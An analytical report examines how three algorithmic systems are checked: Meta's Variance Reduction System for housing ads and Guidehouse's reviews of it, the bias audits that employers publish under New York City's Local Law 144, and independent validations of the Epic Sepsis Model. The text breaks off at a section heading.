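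An advertiser chooses an audience, such as adults living near Chicago, but Meta decides who in that audience sees the ad. Each time Meta has space to show a user an ad, the ads aimed at that user compete in an auction. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California describe this auction in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). They give an ad's total value as the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, plus a score for the ad's quality. If Meta's software predicts that men are more likely to click on an ad for a flat, men will tend to see it more often, even if the landlord wanted to reach everybody.

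The Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act on 21 June 2022, alleging that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics the Act protects, such as race and sex. Meta denied wrongdoing, and a court approved a settlement six days later. Meta had to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, according to the Justice Department's web page on the lawsuit, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. It also had to build what became the Variance Reduction System, which is meant to make the audience that sees a housing ad more closely resemble the audience eligible to see it.

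While an ad runs, the system periodically compares the two audiences, and a machine learning model then raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users. The model receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the gap between the audiences, but not the user's race or sex. Advertisers cannot see the adjustments or what they cost.

### From two audiences to one percentage

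In January 2023 Meta and the department agreed on how to measure the gap and how small it had to be. Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed Meta's figures, describes the method in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first of its five reports with that title. The others followed in October 2023, March 2024, June 2024 and October 2024.

An ad's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one ad on Meta in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the part of that group that saw the ad. Meta measures both in impressions, counting one each time it shows an ad to a user. For each ad, it draws a random sample of up to 6,000 users from the eligible audience, because storing the whole audience would take up too much space.

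The more ads someone saw in the past month, the more they count in the eligible audience. Guidehouse says this weighting counts impressions of housing ads, while Imana and colleagues say it counts impressions of all ads. If Guidehouse is right, a group to whom Meta had shown few housing ads would have a smaller share of the baseline, and the system's target for that group would already be too low.

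Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but does not ask about race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census data on surnames and ZIP codes. Suppose that 55 per cent of Americans with a certain surname are white and 45 per cent are Black, and that a ZIP code is home to 1 in 10,000 white Americans and 3 in 10,000 Black Americans. The relative weights are 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 for white and 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 for Black, so someone with that surname and ZIP code has an estimated 71 per cent chance (1.35/1.90) of being Black. Meta assigns a user to a group when the probability exceeds 50 per cent, so it would count everyone with this surname and ZIP code as Black, although about 29 per cent would be white.

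Meta then adds random noise to the totals for each racial group, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from the totals. Imana and colleagues complain that Meta told neither the public nor the reviewer how much noise it adds. However, Guidehouse writes that Meta's agreement with the department defines the noise parameters, so the amount seems to be hidden only from outsiders other than the department and the reviewer.

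The last step compares the shares of impressions:

variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible share − actual share|

Suppose women and men each make up 50 per cent of the eligible audience, but women receive 42 per cent of the ad's impressions and men 58 per cent. Each share is off by 8 percentage points, and half the sum of the two differences is 8 per cent. Statisticians call this figure the Earth Mover's Distance because it measures how much must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Here, 8 of every 100 impressions would have to move from men to women.

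The agreement sets variance limits of 10 and 5 per cent, and this ad would meet only the first. The agreement uses "coverage" to mean the share of housing ads that stay within a limit, which is unrelated to monitoring coverage. Meta calculates this share at each limit, separately for sex and estimated race, once for ads with at least 300 impressions and again for those with more than 1,000. This gives eight figures every four months, each with its own target.

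### Five reviews with no difference

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid it, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. For each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Meta supplied a scrambled identifier, the dates the ad ran, the eligible and actual impressions by sex and estimated race, and its own variance calculation. Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every ad, counted how many ads were within each limit, and compared the results with Meta's.

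The table gives coverage for ads with at least 300 impressions, with the target in brackets.

| Period | Sex, within 10% | Sex, within 5% | Race, within 10% | Race, within 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–April 2023 | 87.6 (80.6) | 78.1 (68.5) | 75.6 (69.7) | 52.1 (48.5) |
| May–August 2023 | 93.5 (84.8) | 86.7 (73.4) | 80.1 (74.0) | 57.6 (52.6) |
| September–December 2023 | 93.8 (90.2) | 83.8 (78.3) | 81.3 (80.1) | 58.8 (56.8) |
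| January–April 2024 | 94.2 (90.2) | 84.2 (78.3) | 81.4 (80.1) | 59.5 (56.8) |
| May–August 2024 | 93.7 (90.2) | 86.3 (78.3) | 83.8 (80.1) | 64.0 (56.8) |

Meta also met every target for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. Its coverage figures differed from Guidehouse's by 0.0 per cent in all five periods.

This agreement is good evidence that Meta applied the formula correctly to the totals and reported the results honestly, but not that the totals were right. If Meta had recorded 1,000 impressions as going to women when they went to men, both calculations would have produced the same wrong answer. Guidehouse ran no test ads and could not search Meta's logs. An independent auditor gets more access under Meta's August 2026 settlement with US states over child safety, which provides "expansive access to information and resources", according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement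 in child safety trial* (2026).

### Testing the software with invented users

Guidehouse had no record-level data, so it could not repeat the steps that produced the totals. For the first report, it instead combined surnames and ZIP codes from the 2010 census to create about 10,000 simulated users, assigned them to simulated ads and generated impressions at random. Meta and Guidehouse then processed the same users separately and compared results. Meta counted 686 Black users on average and Guidehouse 703, a gap that Meta attributed to the privacy noise. Later tests used a million simulated users and 1,000 ads.

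In the first test, the noise reduced the share of imaginary ads within the 5 per cent limit for race from 54.2 to 32.9 per cent. Random noise usually makes two similar distributions look less alike, so it tends to make Meta's results look worse. Guidehouse later found that noise can instead raise coverage if many ads lie just above a limit, or if many have few impressions, because Meta replaces any negative count with zero. Guidehouse found no bunching just above the limits in the real data, and it considered the treatment of negative counts reasonable.

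The cut-off for estimating race mattered even more in the first test. With no noise in either calculation, raising it from 50 to 60 per cent reduced coverage at the 5 per cent limit from 54.2 to 12.9 per cent. But in Guidehouse's March 2024 test, which used the larger set of imaginary users, the same change raised coverage from 61.6 to 62.3 per cent. Guidehouse accepted Meta's cut-off because financial firms commonly use one between 50 and 60 per cent. That is a fair defence, but the two tests disagree so much that an outsider cannot tell from either how Meta's real figures would have changed.

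Sampling was another source of uncertainty. In October 2023, Guidehouse tested imaginary ads and found that 39.2 per cent were within the 5 per cent limit for race when it used the full eligible audience, compared with 43.6 per cent when it used Meta's samples. This 4.4-point difference is larger than the margin by which Meta met the equivalent target in either of the next two periods. But imaginary ads may behave quite differently from real ones, and the agreement explicitly allowed sampling.

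These tests could reveal mistakes in Meta's software, as long as Meta ran the same software on real users. They could not show how often the race estimates were wrong, because an imaginary user has no true race to compare with the estimate.

### Two errors in Meta's figures

The invented data did lead to one useful discovery. While looking into Guidehouse's sampling results, Meta found a fault in the live software that draws samples of eligible users. Between 24 November and 31 December 2023, about 10 per cent of samples contained fewer than three-quarters of the users requested, and the software raised no alarm. Meta also realised that its live system aimed for 6,000 users per sample, not the 5,000 that Guidehouse had tested.

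To estimate the effect of the fault, Guidehouse assumed that every ad with a sample of fewer than 385 users had failed both limits. This assumption lowered coverage by at most 0.13 percentage points when scaled up from 38 days to the full 122, far less than Meta's smallest margin of 1.2 points. But the cut-off of 385 is lenient, because it is the textbook sample size for estimating a share to within 5 points, and an error of that size is as large as the stricter variance limit. With a full sample of 6,000, the possible error for a share of one half is about 1.3 points. Some of the samples that Guidehouse treated as adequate were therefore probably too small to show whether an ad met the 5 per cent limit.

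The other error came closer to changing the result. On 8 May 2024 Meta told Guidehouse that its calculation had left out some housing ads that advertisers had also tagged with another category, such as employment or credit. The Variance Reduction System had processed these 30,063 ads, but Meta's compliance report at the end of the month still excluded them. Guidehouse's main recalculation matched Meta's figures exactly because it used the same incomplete list.

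When Guidehouse added the missing ads, all eight coverage figures fell, so these ads had done worse than the rest. Coverage for race at the 10 per cent limit fell from 81.4 to 80.5 per cent, against a target of 80.1. Guidehouse also allowed for undersized samples and for ads with large gaps between the impressions counted by sex and by race. On the rounded figures, those two problems could have lowered coverage by another 0.3 points. Together, the three problems would have reduced Meta's 1.3-point margin by 1.2 points, and Meta would still have passed. But the reviewer learned of the missing ads only because Meta reported its own mistake.

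### What a passing score allows

The 42/58 split above has a variance of only 8 per cent, but it would fail the four-fifths rule. Women received 84 per cent of the impressions that their share of the eligible audience implied, and men 116 per cent, a ratio of 0.72. Limits set in percentage points are even more lenient towards small groups.

| Group's share of eligible audience | Its share of actual impressions | Variance | Group's relative likelihood of an impression, compared with everybody else |
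| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 42% | 8% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.82 |
| 12% | 4% | 8% | 0.31 |
| 12% | 7% | 5% | 0.55 |

A minority could therefore receive only a third of its expected impressions of an ad, and the ad would still pass the 10 per cent limit. The four-fifths rule has no special authority over advertising, but the comparison shows that whether an ad passes depends heavily on the measure the two sides negotiated. Guidehouse had the totals needed to calculate such ratios, but its task was to verify compliance with the agreed metrics.

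Upturn, a US non-profit that works on technology and justice, published other criticisms of the measure. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) objects that Meta can meet the targets by "leveling down", or showing an ad less to the favoured group without showing it more to anyone else. For example, if Meta showed an ad 580 times to men and 420 times to women, cutting the men's impressions to 420 would reduce the variance from 8 per cent to zero without showing the ad to women any more often.

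Ebadolahi also criticises the use of impressions instead of people reached. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no variance by sex. The targets also omit combinations such as Black women, as well as disability and national origin, which the department's complaint included. Most of these points come from Imana and colleagues, two of whom gave Ebadolahi feedback, so the two publications are not independent assessments.

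Their most serious objection is that every ad counts equally towards coverage, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could in principle meet the targets using small ads, without changing how it delivers the largest campaigns. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect from about 33,000 political ads on Meta, assuming that housing ads vary similarly in size. Excluding the largest 19 per cent of ads, as the target for race at the 10 per cent limit would allow, removed 78.9 per cent of all impressions, compared with 19 per cent when the same share of ads was excluded at random.

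They offer no evidence that Meta did this, and the Justice Department said the system would operate on all housing ads. Guidehouse could have investigated without new data, because it had the number of impressions for each ad. It needed only to calculate the share of impressions, rather than ads, that fell within each limit.

### An experiment with paired ads

Imana and colleagues also tested the system itself, using only the tools available to an ordinary advertiser. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Meta may reject a housing ad that lacks the label, so they used ads for other things, including golf, a hair product, university courses and insurance. They tested six ads for race and sex on three audiences each, which gave 36 pairs. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions.

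The researchers drew their audiences from North Carolina's public voter list, which records race. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports their region. For the race tests, the researchers therefore included only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from Meta's regional totals.

The variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs without the housing label and below 10 per cent in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5 per cent. The variance by sex was already below 5 per cent in 15 of the 18 pairs without the label, so the system had less to correct. These results support Meta much more strongly than Guidehouse's recalculation does, because the researchers placed the ads themselves.

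The result is partly circular. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences that the labelled ads reached. This favours the labelled ads, because their variance is then measured from their own average. However, a separate check based on how many voters Meta could match to accounts gave nearly the same baseline, 43 per cent Black compared with 42 per cent, so the circularity is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

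Alongside the improvement, labelled ads reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 per cent. In four of six experiments with the hair product ad, both groups compared saw the ad less, as the critics of levelling down had feared. The labelled and unlabelled ads ran on different audiences and may have faced different competition, so these averages are less certain than such precise figures suggest.

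The researchers then divided the $20 equally between four separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than the Variance Reduction System did, at a lower cost per person. A more balanced audience therefore does not seem to require higher costs. Landlords could not do this themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options based on protected characteristics, so Meta would have to divide the budget.

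### The case for the system, and the end of the settlement

By the time it agreed the targets with Meta, the Justice Department had concluded that the system would "substantially reduce" the variances, according to its announcement, reprinted in STL.News' *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The paired ads support that prediction for housing. The agreement also gave the department binding targets, court oversight and regular figures on a system that outsiders had previously studied mostly through experiments.

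In a statement quoted in RTTNews' *Meta, US Dept of Justice Reach Settlement Over Discriminating Housing Ads*, Meta presented the system as progress towards "a more equitable distribution of ads". Meta said the system would match the two audiences by age, sex and estimated race, but the agreed targets do not cover age. Meta also volunteered to extend the system to ads for jobs and credit, where the settlement set no targets. In the researchers' tests, the hair product ad went to an audience that was 60 to 65 per cent Black with no label, 55 to 60 per cent with the job or credit label, and 43 to 44 per cent with the housing label. These figures come from only one ad run on three audiences, but they suggest that the system did much less where Meta had no binding target.

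The settlement expired on 27 June 2026, so it no longer requires Meta to meet the targets or submit figures for review. The Justice Department's page on the case, dated January 2025, lists only the five Guidehouse reports, which cover about 20 of the 41 months in which the targets applied. Those reports cannot show whether Meta still runs the system or how strictly. Researchers could find out without Meta's cooperation by repeating the paired-ad experiment, whose 72 original ads had a combined budget of $1,440.

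## Hiring tools in New York City and the bias audits employers publish

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly "bias audit". *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial algorithms. The city council passed it in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The law sets no numerical targets like those Meta had to meet, and while Meta had to report on every housing ad above a minimum size, employers in practice decide for themselves whether they have to report at all.

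### What the law requires

Most employers lease their hiring software from a vendor. The software gives each applicant a score or recommendation, which recruiters use to decide whom to interview. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies when such a tool uses machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The law covers early screening as well as the final decision, but not a search for people who have yet to apply.

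The employer may use the tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members that the tool selected. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get the group's impact ratio.

In the city's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48 per cent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 per cent), so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for each combination of sex with race or ethnicity.

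When a tool only produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a disparity, because few employers use the median as their cut-off. If 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.33.

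The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. At least 10 business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. A low ratio does not violate Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

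### What the employer decides

Whether the law covers a tool depends partly on how much weight the employer gives it, which applicants have no way to check. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, weights that output more than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a test score 40 per cent of the weight and two other criteria 30 per cent each therefore needs an audit, while one that gives the same score 40 per cent and an interview 45 per cent could need none.

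The employer or the vendor also chooses the auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors. The rules exclude anyone who helped develop or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. The audited company can still pay for the audit.

The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that an employer may leave out some of this data, such as certain periods, if it discloses the choice. They add that the rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect.

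An employer can also rely on an audit that pools records from several employers using the same tool, provided it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. Pooling helps because a small employer may have too few applicants for a stable ratio. But the employers need not be hiring for the same kind of job, and opposite disparities at different employers can cancel out in the pooled results.

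| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employer A | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 0.50 (women) |
| Employer B | 100 of 500 (20%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.50 (men) |
| A and B pooled | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 1.00 |

Both employers could publish the impact ratio of 1.00, and a woman rejected by employer A could not tell from it that men there were twice as likely as women to pass the screening.

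Pooling can also produce a disparity that no single employer has. Suppose one employer selects half of its 800 male and 200 female applicants, and another selects a tenth of its 200 male and 800 female applicants. Each selects men and women at the same rate. Together they select 420 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.43. A pooled ratio, whether high or low, is therefore hard to interpret without separate counts for each employer, which the rules do not require.

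*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough study of the published audits, covers 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports often did not make clear how much of an employer's own data an audit included. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about tools from the vendor HireVue had many identical figures. Pooling data across employers might explain this, but the reports left the reason unclear.

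An auditor may use test data if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The city has not defined statistical significance for these audits or set any standard for test data. An employer that does not ask applicants about race or sex may also qualify to use test data, because its records cannot support the calculation. About 16 per cent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found used test data. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, which will tend to give every group a similar result however the real tool behaves.

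### Applicants of unknown race or sex

The city does not let auditors infer race from surnames and addresses, which is the method Meta used. Auditors therefore leave applicants who decline to state their race or sex out of the ratios, and the summary reports only how many there were. In the 2025 study, 83 per cent of the audits left out some applicants for this reason, and in several, those left out far outnumbered those included.

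Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing answers could move each ratio. Their method can be applied to the city's example, in which the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84. Another 250 applicants are of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall to 170 of 640 and the ratio to 0.51. If it selected them all instead, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

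With this method, the true value of 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.80, the limit in the four-fifths rule. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

An auditor may also omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as long as the summary still gives the group's numbers and selection rate. The only ratio below 0.80 in the city's illustration is for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. Selecting one more would raise the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90, so there is a statistical case for leaving it out. But Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted a fifth of all ratios under this rule, mostly those for Indigenous groups,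 so Indigenous applicants learn the least from the audits.

### Why a missing audit proves little

In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list of mostly firms that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for employers such as restaurants or warehouses. The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, with only 11 employers having posted both.

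The students found no audit on the websites of 95 per cent of the employers they checked, but this does not show how many broke the law. An employer might use no automated tool, or might give its tool too little weight for the law to apply. It might have posted an audit where the students did not find it. Or it might have broken the law, either by never commissioning an audit or by not publishing the results. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

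The researchers call this situation "null compliance". They could count the employers that had published an audit, but not those required to. The 18 reports would mean 90 per cent compliance if 20 of the 391 employers had needed an audit, but only 6 per cent if 300 had.

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. Publishing them could lead to a discrimination case, which could cost much more than a year of daily fines for not publishing ($547,500 at the highest rate). Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.80, though it may have stopped using the tool. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80. Employers with worse figures may not have published them, or the tools may have been mostly fair by this measure.

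The later study found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53 per cent of audits. This contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to, because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios and the later sample was larger. The finding also shows that many employers will publish an unflattering figure. Neither study could include the audits that employers kept private.

### The state's audit of the city

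The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that conducts bias audits, including those with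 the matching HireVue figures, and would probably gain business from stricter enforcement.

The 17 were potential violations, and some may concern the same company, so it does not follow that more than half of the companies broke the law. But the large gap between 1 and 17 suggests that DCWP's check was superficial. DLA Piper notes that DCWP staff had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Neither review could find an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing, because the 32 companies came from Cornell researchers' and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of employers with published audits.

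DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, and it received very few. When the state auditors rang the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

In its response, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to depend on complaints. The point about resources is reasonable, but DCWP lacked evidence partly because it did little to look for it. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, monitor the yearly audits and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the state auditors identified.

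### What a rejected applicant can do with a ratio

A rejected Black applicant might find an impact ratio of 0.70 for Black candidates on the employer's website. This means that, in the data the auditor used, the tool selected Black candidates at 70 per cent of the rate for the most selected group. Those data may come mostly from other employers, and the ratio does not explain why this applicant was rejected. It also does not show whether human recruiters would have been fairer, so the applicant cannot tell whether avoiding the tool would have helped. An applicant who suspects discrimination by age or disability will usually find no ratio, because the law requires ratios only for sex, race and ethnicity.

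Applicants can ask what type of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them, and the employer has 30 days to answer. The law does not give them a right to see their own scores. They may request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the agency's web page on the law, lists three failures that people can report: no audit, no published summary and no notice. Claims of discrimination go to the city's Commission on Human Rights instead. Local Law 144 creates no new right to sue, but it leaves existing rights intact. The Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) confirms that federal discrimination law protects applicants whom an automated tool rejects before any person sees their application. In such a case, a ratio of 0.70 could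 help justify a demand for the employer's own records, though it would not prove discrimination by itself.

### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, describes his first ten months. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the agency's budget and staff, and a new research and analytics division gives it more capacity for investigations that involve data. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, and the firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Levine can also subpoena employers' internal records, which DCWP could use to establish whether a company that had published nothing was using a covered tool. The Cornell students had no way to establish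 this.

City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 borrows from Local Law 144 but requires notices to applicants and employees instead of bias audits. Connecticut courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination claims, so employers there will have some reason to test their tools but no duty to publish the results.

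## Sepsis alerts and hospitals' checks on the models they use

A New York employer can rely on a bias audit that pools several employers' data. Similarly, an American hospital that buys a model to predict illness can rely on the developer's accuracy figures, or it can check the model on its own patients. Researchers have studied this choice most closely for the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health records company Epic Systems developed and hospitals deploy.

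Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early treatment saves lives, and each hour of delay is associated with a 4 per cent increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). But the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, are also common in patients who do not have sepsis.

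The software uses vital signs, laboratory results and other data from a patient's health record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold, the software can alert a nurse or doctor, who decides what to do. A higher score means a higher risk of sepsis, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60 per cent chance.

To measure accuracy, analysts must decide afterwards which patients had sepsis and when it began. No single test establishes either, so they apply a rule to the records. Epic, a hospital and a university team can differ in the rule they apply, the patients they include and when they read the score, so they can report different accuracies without any of them making a mistake.

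### The Michigan study

Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Across 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients, they found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67 per cent. It would have raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18 per cent of the total, but only 843 of those had sepsis, a precision of 12 per cent.

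A correct alert is of little use if doctors have already begun treatment. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis that the model identified had not received antibiotics in time. The hospital would have had to look at about 38 flagged patients to find one the alert might have helped.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis from billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise. Hospitals assign billing codes to get paid, and a code may show that a patient had sepsis but not when it started. An analyst then cannot easily tell whether the model predicted the sepsis or its score rose only after doctors had noticed it.

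Later evidence from other hospitals was closer to Michigan's result than to Epic's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. The results varied between hospitals far more than chance would explain, so this average is a poor guide to the model's performance at any one hospital.

The original model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the doctor's own suspicion could raise a patient's score. Kamran and colleagues tested this in 2024 by counting only scores from before treatment began. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, so in that test the scores were not useful to a doctor who did not yet suspect sepsis.

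### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of algorithm, and each health system can train it on data from its own past patients. Epic also stopped using billing codes to define sepsis and switched to Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on signs of organ damage around the time doctors order antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection).

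*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test so far, covering 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan's. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
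| AUC, one result per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC, each score judged on the next 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Precision, one result per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Precision, each score judged on the next 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

These AUCs per visit are consistent with the range of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic staff gave the researchers in a video meeting. The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7 to 14 per cent. Currey and Tarabichi's earlier test in one emergency department, published in 2025, found an AUC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old.

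The two precision rows differ so much because they define a correct alert differently. The per-visit figure counts an alert as correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the visit, perhaps days afterwards. The other figure counts each score above the threshold as correct only if sepsis follows within four hours. At Michigan, about one flagged patient in eight went on to develop sepsis, but only one high score in 69 was followed by sepsis within four hours. A developer could therefore advertise the first figure accurately while nurses had good reason to complain about the second. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

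The bottom row affects the claim that the model caught 60 per cent of cases. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent, or about 42 per cent of all cases.

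A hospital also can't simply copy another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have missed more sepsis cases than the intended 40 per cent.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues ran the revised model for more than five months at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts without showing doctors its scores. They then compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis.

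| Definition | Main use | Cases in 198,494 visits | AUC | Precision at a balanced threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model has its highest AUC on SEP-1 and its highest precision on Sepsis-3. Precision depends heavily on how many cases a definition finds, while AUC does not.

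The choice of patients mattered at least as much. In about two-thirds of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home. Few of these patients had sepsis, and a model can easily give most of them a low score. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The 2021 Michigan study included only admitted patients, so the rise from 0.63 to 0.89 exaggerates how much Epic improved the model. The comparison of both versions on the same patients is much fairer.

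The revised model seems to give more warning before doctors act. When Wong and colleagues moved the deadline earlier, to the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no drop for Sepsis-3 when they used only scores from before doctors ordered cultures or antibiotics. But when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, another sign of suspicion, the AUC fell to 0.75. This drop is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that performance before clinical recognition did not degrade significantly.

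None of these figures shows whether the alerts save lives. One before-and-after study of Epic's model reported 44 per cent lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital. Dutta and colleagues consider the study open to serious bias, because it identified patients from billing codes, and staff watching for sepsis may have recorded more of the mild cases.

### How a useful alert spoils its own record

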